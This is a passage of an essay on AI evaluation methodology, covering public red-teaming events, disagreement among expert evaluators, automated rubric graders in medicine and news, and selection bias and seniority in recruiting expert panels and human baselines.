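Public red-teaming events widen the pool of testers much further. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make the leading language models produce harmful content. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers removed enough technical barriers for novices and even children to take part alongside security consultants and doctoral students. By comparison, OpenAI recruited just over 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, mostly from cybersecurity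 and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

Gillespie and colleagues think the event proved that organisers can bring together a wider range of perspectives than most company red teams have. As a precedent, they cite social media companies, which at first relied on their own employees to decide what was harmful and often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. However, a large turnout does not show that the volunteers found failures the companies had missed, and people who attend a hacking conference do not represent the public well.

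The task was also quite different from ordinary use. Someone trying to provoke a model into hateful language behaves very differently from a patient asking about a headache, and none of the participants in the Oxford study were trying to make the chatbot fail. Anthropic once told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and had them judge the results. Most untrained people may be able to judge whether a response is insulting, but they would not be able to judge whether a drug dose is correct. Wider recruitment can also harm the people recruited. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to draw on their own marginalisation for a test can easily become transactional.

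For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found the events useful for public education, because people learn to use AI systems while staying alert to their failures. But the public can test only systems that companies have already built, and has no direct say in those still in development.

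Singh and colleagues also argue that prompting a model is too narrow a test, because failures can come from how a company works or from where people use its product. A volunteer prompting a chatbot might discover that it gives bad advice about warfarin, but could not discover that a clinic had closed its telephone line and sent patients to the chatbot instead.

### The evaluator effect

Another argument for more testers comes from usability research, the study of how easily people can use software and other products. Specialists looking for problems in the same product list very different ones. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed 11 studies of three common methods and found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Researchers usually calculate agreement by dividing the number of problems both evaluators found by the number at least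 one of them found. If two evaluators each report 20 problems, they have about 16 in common at 65% agreement and about two at 5%. These differences appeared among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

For *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch recordings of the same four test sessions. The evaluators reported 93 different problems in total. All four reported 20% of these, while 46% appeared on only one person's list. Since they watched the same recordings, the differences must have come from what each person noticed or considered a problem. People testing an AI system usually hold their own conversations with it, so their lists would probably overlap even less.

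Evaluators may not realise how little they agree. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists*, the problems reported by any two of 11 specialists overlapped by an average of only 9%, yet they felt that they largely agreed. A panel of senior experts who believe they have found the main problems could be making the same mistake.

The percentages are rough because two people may describe one problem in different words, and a researcher has to decide whether to count it once or twice. Strict matching would make agreement look worse than it is. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* found that only one of the studies it reviewed explained how the researchers matched descriptions.

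Even so, a list of failures from a single tester is probably far from complete, and more testers help because each notices things that others happened to miss. Variety helps because some testers can find faults that others never would. Suppose that an AI system has two faults. Each physician on a team of ten has a 30% chance of finding the first, but none will find the second, because it appears only when someone leaves out a fact that physicians always mention. The team has a 97% chance of finding the first fault and no chance of finding the second. If five patients take the place of five physicians, and each patient has a 30% chance of finding the second fault and no chance of finding the first, the team has an 83% chance of finding each. Adding ten more physicians to the original team would have raised the chance of finding the first fault by less than three percentage points and left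 the chance of finding the second at zero.

This evidence doesn't favour ordinary users over experts, since the specialists who overlapped by 9% were experts themselves. The practical difference is that ordinary users cost less. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total, less than one physician would earn in a 40-hour week at the rates Mercor advertised.

### What ordinary users cannot recognise

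One objection is that lay testers often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of a patient. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The raters were few and mostly young, but the Oxford participants also had trouble recognizing wrong answers when they had to choose among a model's suggestions. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

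How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A failure of substance is an answer that is wrong or lacks something important, even though the system had all the information it needed. Somebody who knows the right answer has to spot it. In a failure of interaction, the system could have given good advice, but the user left out necessary facts, or did not understand or act on the answer. Ordinary users are the best source of interaction failures because they produce them without trying.

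The Oxford results contain both kinds. When given the full scenario, the models failed to name a relevant condition only about 5% of the time, so nearly all of the participants' trouble with conditions came from the interaction. But the models still chose the wrong action 44% of the time, which is mostly a failure of substance. The researchers knew that figure only because three doctors had decided the right actions beforehand, and no participant could have reported it.

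The researchers found even the failures of interaction only through that kind of preparation. The participants who produced these failures generally didn't know anything had gone wrong, and the researchers could count them because they had an answer key from seven doctors with an average of 24 years in practice. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) describes a university competition with a similar division of work, in which students and staff put their own health questions to AI models and seven medical professionals compared the answers.

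Some failures of interaction also take expertise to recognise. Suppose the woman with the bladder infection never mentions her warfarin, and the chatbot never asks what else she is taking. She gets a clear and friendly answer about her leftover antibiotic and sees no reason to complain. A physician reading the conversation would probably notice the missing question. But if the physician had tested the chatbot herself, she might never have produced that conversation, because she would have mentioned the warfarin.

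## The case for turning expert judgement into automated graders

Physicians have time to read only a tiny fraction of patients' conversations with a chatbot. Supporters of automated grading therefore want experts to spend their limited time writing and checking standards that software can apply to any number of answers. A physician might need an hour to write a rule that a chatbot must ask what else a patient takes before advising on an antibiotic. An automated grader could then check a million conversations for that question.

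People who lack the expertise to write grading standards can still use them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) assessed the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, although its own raters had no clinical training. It reused rubrics that physicians had written for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, and had the model GPT-4.1 check 41,180 criteria. On a sample of 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another.

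Unlike EuroExec's method, an automated grader can also score new models after the experts have left. Goldfarb and colleagues add that experts may be more reliable when they turn their knowledge into explicit procedures, because decades of psychology research have often found that simple mechanical rules predict outcomes better than clinicians' unstructured judgement.

### How Forum AI builds a grader

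Forum AI published its method in October 2026, with a first application to news. The company wanted to grade how well AI models choose their sources and whether they treat political questions neutrally.

It begins by interviewing senior people, including former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and executives of large financial institutions. The interviews have taken several hundred hours across all its fields. Interviewers show the experts real AI answers and ask what they noticed and what would have changed their verdict. The technique comes from Klein's research and resembles the questioning that revealed which cues the neonatal nurses were using.

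A small group at Forum AI then turns the transcripts into draft standards and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently. The standards define six types of source: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial and informal. They also include a separate mark for whether a government controls the outlet. A formula from the expert panel combines the source type and this mark into a score from 0 to 100.

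Next, a largely separate pool of raters, such as tenured scholars and veteran journalists, labels a set of AI answers according to the standards. A senior expert settles disagreements. If raters keep disagreeing about one standard, the company rewrites it. The most senior people therefore spend their time on interviews and disputes, and others do most of the labelling.

Engineers calibrate the automated grader only after the grading standards are set. They compare its verdicts with the experts' labels, adjust it where agreement is lowest and test it again. The standards don't change during this stage, so engineers can improve agreement only by changing the grader. They stop when agreement no longer improves or is about as good as agreement between experts. Finally, they test the grader on held-out answers, which nobody used to adjust it.

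### What the agreement scores mean

Raw agreement can be misleading. If two graders each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can handle more than two raters and missing ratings.

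Forum AI aimed for agreement between its experts, measured by alpha, of at least 0.67. Its target for the automated grader was an F1 of 0.70 against the experts' settled labels. F1 is high only if the grader finds most of the cases in a category and is usually right when it assigns that category.

| What the graders judged | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Automated grader against settled labels (F1) |
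|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control of the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality of the answer | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so a higher number on the right does not mean that the grader outperformed the experts.

Forum AI also tested whether a capable model could build a source grader without the experts. It gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a short description of the task and some unlabelled examples, and asked each to build one. The expert-guided grader's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 for the grader Claude Code built without guidance and 0.30 for the one Codex built. The expert-guided grader also used Claude Code, so a stronger model cannot explain its lead over the unguided Claude Code grader.

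The comparison was hardly fair, though, because the agents never saw Forum AI's definition of a bad source, which included commercial content and informal sources. They invented their own five-point scales instead. Part of the gap may exist only because a grader does better when it knows the definition. Giving the agents the written standards without the labels would have shown how much the labels added, and Goldfarb and colleagues plan experiments to separate such effects.

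Some independent evidence suggests that models need experts' help with standards. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method for generating rubrics automatically recovered only 53.8% of the criteria in human-written ones, even though it started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

Forum AI's grader did much worse on whole responses than on individual sources. It averaged the scores of all the sources in each response, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two unguided graders did even worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. A grader can evidently classify most individual sources correctly and still be a poor guide to which responses have good sourcing, which is what a developer would usually want to know.

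Only two experts labelled each test set of roughly 100 to 160 items, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have produced different labels. Forum AI has a commercial interest in the result and designed both sides of the comparison. It keeps its test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Source type is probably the easiest quality to grade, and the company has yet to validate its grader for factual accuracy. It would also need new experts and standards for medicine or finance.

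### When the experts disagree

Validating a grader against experts is harder when the experts disagree with each other. OpenAI had this problem with *GDPval*, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). People with at least four years' experience in each occupation based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a professional's work without being told which was which.

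Each comparison took an expert more than an hour, and OpenAI collected nine per task, or 1,980 per model, so it also trained an automated grader. Two verdicts counted as full agreement if they were the same, half if only one was a tie, and none if they were opposite. By this measure, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

Graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree half the time, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the automated grader was 16 points above it. The five-point difference is nearly a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

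Disagreement among experts limits the test. Suppose there are no ties and every comparison has a right answer, which each expert independently finds about 82% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, nearly always because both were right. A perfect grader would agree with an individual expert only about 82% of the time, and to score higher it would have to repeat the expert's mistakes. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's grader was right about 75% of the time.

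There may often be no single right answer. One lawyer may prefer a cautious memo and another a decisive one, and both may have good reasons. A grader that matches the first lawyer has learned that lawyer's preferences. Forum AI refers such disputes to a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. That gives the engineers a clear target but hides that good experts disagreed.

The GDPval grader was less reliable on the stronger OpenAI models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own work. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for instance because they required internet access. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Graders will probably become harder to validate as models improve, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison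 by experts.

The experts in EuroExec disagreed about as much. Arnal and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similarly two experts ranked the same answers. The correlation was 0.34 for the experts' stated preferences, 0.35 for their quality scores and 0.43 for checklist coverage. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.34 means two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, and 0.43 means about 72%.

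Arnal and colleagues then had another model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade the answers in the same three ways. Its correlation with individual experts was between 0.47 and 0.51, higher than the experts' correlation with each other. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge, because if experts' verdicts vary partly at random, a more consistent grader can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other.

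The automated grader also exaggerated the differences between models. The experts' average quality scores were 4.14 for Fable 5 and 3.04 for Mistral Large, a gap of 1.10 points. The automated grader's averages were 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82. Arnal and colleagues think these more extreme scores produced the higher correlations. But stretching scores does not change their order, so the automated grader must also have ordered the answers more consistently.

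In the study by Arnal and colleagues, the automated grader ranked all six models in the same order as the experts did. It may have done so by judging each answer well, or by consistently favouring the style of the stronger models. A grader that favoured style would rank the models correctly but overlook the answers in which a strong model failed. The automated grader also gave GPT-5.5 only 51% of the checklist points, while the experts gave it 58%, a difference that could matter a great deal to a company with a fixed pass mark. The study tested only one automated grader, so others may behave differently.

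Sometimes experts disagree too much for their ratings to give an automated grader a standard to match. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (June 2026), Yao, Sun and colleagues had two experts rate 21 AI-generated analyses on a seven-point scale. The analyses were meant to find genes that predict which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement by comparing the differences between the analyses with the differences between the raters, was −0.15, indicating no agreement beyond chance.

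The two experts' scores differed by only 0.67 points on average. But the analyses received such similar scores that this disagreement outweighed the differences between them, and in a small sample the coefficient can then fall below zero. Ratings this inconsistent can't be used to tell a good automated grader from a bad one. The experts' typical disagreement was also larger than the effect in the study's main finding, which was that a package of research instructions raised the models' average score by 0.39 points.

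### Lenient graders in medicine

Automated graders do best when there is a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers to exam-style questions against the correct answer. Pairs of physicians agreed at an average kappa of 0.61. The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians averaged 0.71 against the consensus of the other nine.

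However, the physicians could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise. The typical physician did so 3% of the time on the easiest questions, rising to 14% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash had the same option and never used it, so an evaluator who relied on the model would get no warning about which verdicts needed a specialist. Four of the five models that graded their own answers also scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did.

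Most patients' questions come without a reference answer, and often without all the facts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested four models on 50 HealthBench conversations after deleting the second half of the user's last message in each. A good reply would recognise that information was missing. Four automated graders and two independent clinicians then judged a sample of 50 replies.

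The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the replies and the other accepted 70%, while the four automated graders accepted between 66% and 84%. All four graders were clearly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other. The kappa between the two clinicians was just 0.47, so how lenient the graders look depends heavily on which clinician sets the standard.

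Combining the graders did not solve the problem. All four graders accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those and the other clinician rejected five. Having a model grade its own replies was worse. GPT-5.5 marked 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three graders marked 30% of them on average.

The study was small, and it deleted text crudely. Many cuts fell mid-word, and some messages remained answerable. However, the grader's excess leniency was larger in the cases that Afrasyab considered clinically realistic. Experts can correct an overall failure rate for such leniency by checking a sample of the verdicts, but this will not reveal every bad reply the grader accepted.

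Tuning an automated grader to physicians' ratings can make it more accurate on some qualities but not others. In *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), six physicians rated reports on difficult published cases, and the researchers used those ratings to tune a grader that then scored 3,040 reports. In a check on separate cases, tuning cut the grader's average error on factual accuracy from 1.22 to 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The error on safety rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07. The error on the quality of the final conclusion stayed at 1.67, so giving every report 1.5 would have been more accurate.

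### Errors that no criterion names

Even a grader that follows its rubric perfectly may miss a dangerous answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one medical error in each of many AI answers, then graded the original and altered versions with the same rubric. On HealthBench and each of two similar benchmarks, the most common result was the same score for both versions. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score.

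On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. With ties counted as half a win, the original won 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two criteria per question instead of HealthBench's eleven.

Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the missed errors usually judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, which the rubrics were especially poor at detecting. A physician writing a rubric about chest pain will naturally include a criterion about calling an ambulance, so a grader can catch an answer that tells the patient to wait. But no physician can list every drug an answer might mention and every wrong dose it might give.

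Naming a type of error in the grading criteria helps an automated grader catch it. When the researchers added criteria for the kinds of error they had planted, the grader caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors. It also flagged some real studies as fabricated, particularly ones published after its training data ended.

A grader that looks up facts depends less on someone anticipating errors in advance. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally and had an AI system check each claim against search results. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. Fact-checking would also be little help with an answer whose only fault is failing to ask a question, because there is no false claim to look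 up.

Because the researchers planted the errors, their results do not show how often rubrics miss the errors that models make on their own. But other evidence also suggests that physicians' rubrics are incomplete. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five AI models to look for flaws in the HealthBench Professional rubrics. By majority vote, the models found that the rubric lacked a needed criterion in 89% of the conversations. The models often disagreed about which rubrics had which flaws, so this percentage is only a rough estimate.

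Dixit and Hosseini also found that the wording of criteria affects scores. Some criteria award full marks for "at least one of the following", so an answer with one item earns as much as one with four. Splitting these criteria into separate items lowered scores by up to 15.9 points in the affected conversations. The order of the six models they compared did not change. EuroExec's automated grader also preserved the order but got the size of the gaps wrong. Automated graders seem better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a model is safe enough to use.

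Automated graders can misapply even explicit criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes graders that overlooked stated requirements or added their own. In medicine, a grader could make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone checked.

One way to find criteria missing from a rubric is to have a reviewer judge answers without seeing it. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes a deliberately weak answer that still satisfies the rubric, the reviewer lists the answer's faults, and the valid ones become new criteria. But the reviewer has to recognise the faults. Once a physician has noticed a missing warfarin warning and added a criterion for it, an automated grader can check every conversation about antibiotics for the same omission. Until then, the grader will probably give full marks to a clear and friendly answer that omits the warning.

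## Who can be recruited and whom they represent

To catch the missing warfarin warning, an evaluator has to recruit a physician who would notice it. Suppose a country has 1,000 suitable physicians and 200 of them would notice the omission, many because they run busy clinics for patients on blood thinners. If 5% of those 200 agree to take part and 20% of the other 800 do, the volunteers will include 10 physicians who would notice and 160 who would not. A random panel of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one who would notice if it were drawn from all 1,000 physicians, but a 46% chance if it were drawn from the volunteers.

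Selection bias is error that arises because the people who take part differ from those they are meant to represent. It can enter when evaluators choose whom to contact, when people accept or decline, when evaluators screen applicants, and when participants drop out.

### From a profession to a panel

Federal judges in the United States are unusually easy to find. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers listed active judges from public directories and randomly sampled 502. Physicians have licensing registers, but nobody keeps a complete list of company executives. Recruiters such as Mercor depend on people who answer advertisements, which leaves out anyone who is not looking for extra work or does not read listings in English. If nobody from a region takes part, testers may not notice when an AI system recommends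 a drug that hospitals there do not stock.

Recruiting in many countries helps with this. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* reports that OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who practise in 60 countries, an average of about four per country. One physician in Kenya is enough to notice that a chatbot has given a Kenyan patient an American emergency number. But with so few physicians in each country, an error about how local hospitals treat a rare heart condition could still go unnoticed.

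Evaluators can also limit whom they recruit by choosing which work to test. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations with the highest total earnings within nine large sectors of the American economy, provided at least 60% of the work was digital. They left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people. A senior lawyer could therefore contribute a contract but not the negotiation that led to it. Senior people probably spend more of their time on the excluded tasks than junior people do, so GDPval is likely to miss more of the ways a model would fail senior people.

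The experts who are invited also have to agree to take part. Of the 502 judges in the Northwestern sample, 112 responded, or 22%. According to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*, nearly one in four respondents, or about 27 judges, used AI tools daily or weekly. Sampling error could shift that share by about eight percentage points either way, but the 390 judges who did not respond could shift it much further. If none of them used AI that often, the share for the whole sample would be about 5%, and if all of them did, it would be 83%. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges who use AI every week may well be more willing to answer questions about it.

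Testing an AI system takes far more time than answering a survey, so experts are probably less likely to agree to it. People who distrust AI may decline, although they might be the most determined to find its faults. A judge also has to consider whether paid work for an AI developer could create a conflict of interest in a later case. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because evaluators tend to describe only the people who took part. Arnal and colleagues, for instance, explain how Sovrano chose EuroExec's 47 experts but not how many people it approached or how many declined.

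Screening removes more people, some of them qualified. OpenAI required GDPval's experts to have at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. These rules could exclude an accountant who has prepared company tax returns for 30 years without managing anyone, and who would spot a wrong depreciation rule faster than a finance director. A qualified hospital director might refuse to take the quiz.

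Finally, some people leave before they finish. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) shows how this can distort a result. The researchers gave judges at a Florida conference a questionnaire that included three short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most of the judges said ten.

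Of the 295 judges who returned the questionnaire, 252 answered all three puzzles, 36 answered one or two, and seven answered none. Judges who answered all three were right 41% of the time. Those who answered one or two were right on 27% of the puzzles they answered, perhaps because they skipped the ones they found difficult. Including their answers lowers the overall figure by one percentage point, because there were so few of them. If half the judges had skipped some puzzles, the results of those who answered all three would have been a much poorer guide to the whole group.

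People have more reason to drop out of AI evaluations. EuroExec's contributors could stop at any time, and grading took more than 4,000 hours, an average of about 85 per contributor. That is about two working weeks, which someone who runs a company would find hard to spare. The people who stay to the end are likely to have lighter schedules, and if the most knowledgeable people leave first, the evaluation may miss failures that take a long time to check.

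### How senior the experts are

The experts finally recruited are often less senior than the word "expert" suggests. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) describe how 160 physicians from 14 specialties spent two months reviewing the questions, answers and explanations used to train the Chinese medical AI model of the same name. Only 10% of the physicians were chief medical officers, a label that may translate the Chinese title for the highest grade of hospital doctor. The rest were residents, doctors still in specialist training, with 43% of the physicians in their third year or later and 47% in their first or second.

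The amount of work probably made this unavoidable. At least two licensed clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items that Ding and colleagues kept. An equal split would give each physician almost 3,900 approvals, or about 65 a day for two months without a day off. The 16 chief medical officers would then have given a tenth of the approvals, and they may well have given fewer.

The reviewers gave the lowest score for medical accuracy to only 0.44% of the items with complete records. The items may have contained few errors, or doctors early in their training may have missed some. To distinguish these explanations, the chief medical officers could have reviewed a random sample of items that residents had already approved, without seeing the residents' scores. If they had found errors in 3% of those items, the residents would have been missing most of the errors.

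This was mainly a review of training data, but AI evaluations recruit from the same pool of people. EuroExec's contributors all had business and management backgrounds in Europe. Sovrano paid them a fixed monthly stipend based on what early-career professionals earn in their countries. Few serving executives would accept such terms, but an experienced manager between jobs might do so for interesting part-time work, so the stipend does not prove that the contributors were early in their careers. The published account of the recruitment does not give their years of experience or previous posts, so some of the people who defined a good executive decision may never have been executives.

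GDPval's experts look considerably more senior, with an average of 14 years' experience. They had worked for employers such as Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Justice. However, the minimum was four years, so some may have been fairly junior, and the average does not show how many. HealthBench's numbers of physicians and countries indicate how widely OpenAI recruited, but not how experienced the physicians were.

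Replacing senior people with junior ones does not always make an evaluation worse. The studies of physicians and journal reviewers suggest that seniority is often a weak guide to good judgement. The loss is likely to be greatest for failures that people learn to recognise only by encountering them. Suppose doctors in some specialty see a particular complication once every five years on average, at random. After one year of practice, 82% of them would never have seen it, compared with 45% after four years and 6% after 14 years. A panel of first-year residents could be excellent at checking doses against a reference work and still overlook an answer that put a patient at risk of that complication.

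Readers can judge which of these applies if they know how experienced the panel is. The word "expert" alone is not enough, because it can mean a first-year resident in one study and a professional with 14 years' experience in another.

### Judges

Judges are probably the hardest senior experts to recruit. They are few and busy, and they have good reason to avoid paid work for companies that might appear in their courts. Psychologists and legal scholars have still run experiments on hundreds of judges, mostly at meetings the judges were already attending.

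*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) examines whether judges make the same systematic errors as other people. A shorter account, *Judging by Heuristic* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2002), reports that 167 federal magistrate judges filled in a brief questionnaire at an educational conference. Magistrate judges help district judges with their caseloads and can preside over trials if both sides agree. Alliance for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, puts their number today at roughly 600, so a sample of 167 would be more than a quarter of them.

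One question described a prisoner's lawsuit and a penalty that a court had imposed on him for bringing it. All the judges read the same facts, but the researchers randomly told each judge one of three results of the appeal, then asked which result had been most likely. Of the 54 judges told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% picked that as the most likely result, compared with 27.8% of the 54 told that the court had cancelled the penalty. Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias.

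Samples of this size are large enough for such a conclusion, because the difference is about 54 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Each judge read a randomly assigned result, so the difference must have come from what the judges read rather than from the kind of judge who attends conferences.

Such a sample is much less useful for estimating how often judges make errors in court. A judge who answers a hypothetical question in a conference room has no lawyers arguing both sides and no opinion to write. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge in their later review that no study provides a usable estimate of how many cases such errors affect. Similarly, judges who test a legal AI system at a conference could prove that it has a particular fault, but a few prepared questions would not show how often lawyers would encounter it.

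The Florida study got closer to covering a whole group of judges. The researchers handed out their questionnaire at the start of a session at the annual meeting of the state's circuit judges, when no other session was running. Most of the judges at the meeting attended, and nearly half of all the circuit judges in Florida completed the puzzles in it. They answered anonymously and without pay, and could withhold their answers from publication, which only one did. The judges had come for the meeting, so an interest in psychology probably had little effect on who took part.

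This method recruits many judges but gets very little time from each. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes, so the 295 judges together gave roughly 74 hours, less than the average EuroExec grader gave alone. An evaluator who needs a few judgements from a large share of a profession could copy the Florida design, but it would not work for grading long documents.

Another option is to reuse answers that judges have already given. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) drew on an earlier experiment in which 31 federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The original researchers wrote four versions of the case, varying whether the defendant was more or less sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. The law does not usually allow judges to favour a party for being likeable, so the experiment could show how closely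 they follow it. Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on the sympathetic portrayal, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like the judges, but none worked. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might behave differently.

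An evaluator who recruited only students would have concluded that GPT-4o decided the case much as people do, while one who recruited only judges would have concluded that it did not. This is unusually direct evidence that replacing senior people with junior ones can reverse a finding, but it does not show that the judges were the better standard. Many lawyers would think that the students and GPT-4o applied the law more faithfully. Others would say that the experienced judges noticed something about justice that a strict reading leaves out.

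The sample was also small. With only 31 judges split between two portrayals of the defendant, the share who rule one way has to differ between the two groups by roughly 35 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A sample this small can reveal a large effect but could easily miss a moderate one, so it gives better evidence that sympathy affected the judges than that precedent did not. Reusing a published experiment saves judges' time, but the experiment may be in a model's training data.

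### Who supplies the human baseline

Posner and Saran's results would have looked quite different with another baseline group, and claims that an AI system performs as well as doctors also depend on who the baseline is. To test SafeMed-R1, Ding and colleagues wrote 30 short cases, each with at least one trap involving medicines, such as a dose too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The model and five first- or second-year residents answered the cases. Two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

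The model averaged 4.73 on medical correctness and the residents averaged 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On medication safety, consistency with guidelines and clinical usefulness, the model's median score was 5 and the residents' was 4. Ding and colleagues accurately describe the residents as junior clinicians, but a reader could easily remember the result as a model beating doctors at medication safety. The pharmacist on the rating panel might have done much better than the residents on medication safety, because spotting dangerous doses and combinations is a large part of a pharmacist's job.

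There were also only five residents. The statistical tests compared ratings across the 30 cases, so they account for the chance that another 30 cases might have given a different result, but not for the chance that another five residents would have done better or worse. Solving this would require adding residents rather than cases.

Microsoft compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. This is a sensible comparison for a first appointment, which is often with a generalist. But a generalist who cannot explain a patient's symptoms will usually refer the patient to a specialist. Comparing the system with specialists in every relevant field would show whether it could replace that referral, though specialists are much harder to recruit.

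GDPval's baseline is stronger in this respect, because it compared models' work with that of professionals who had passed OpenAI's screening. In 2025, graders judged work by Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Matching people with an average of 14 years' experience nearly half the time means much more than matching a first-year trainee would. But each task's comparison was with one professional's work, and another equally experienced person might have produced something better or worse.

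The most senior baseline is not always the most useful. A hospital that wants AI to draft the notes residents now write needs to know whether it does this better than residents, but it needs a comparison with pharmacists if it wants to stop having them check prescriptions. Results can mislead when evaluators recruit whoever is available and readers then apply the findings to a decision that needs a different comparison.

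### Many questions from a few authors

When experts are hard to recruit, evaluators often ask each one for more questions. These extra questions add less information than the same number from new authors would, because questions by one author tend to be similar. For example, one EuroExec author might write mostly about retail and expect every answer to include yearly costs. A model that leaves out yearly costs would then lose points on all of that author's questions for the same weakness.

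Survey statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the clustered sample:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of questions and m is the number per author. The similarity of one author's questions is r, the correlation between a model's results on two questions by the same author. If r is 0, one author's questions are no more alike than questions by different authors, and every question counts in full. If r is 1, an author's second question adds no information beyond the first.

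EuroExec has 413 questions by 47 authors, so m is about 8.8. Nobody has published r for these questions. If r were 0.2, the calculation would give 413 / (1 + 7.8 × 0.2), or about 160. The table shows how r affects this number and the margin of error for the best model's result, 56.9% of questions solved.

| Assumed r | Effective number of questions | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
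| 0 | 413 | ±4.8 |
| 0.05 | 297 | ±5.6 |
| 0.2 | 161 | ±7.6 |
| 0.5 | 84 | ±10.6 |
| 1 | 47 | ±14.2 |

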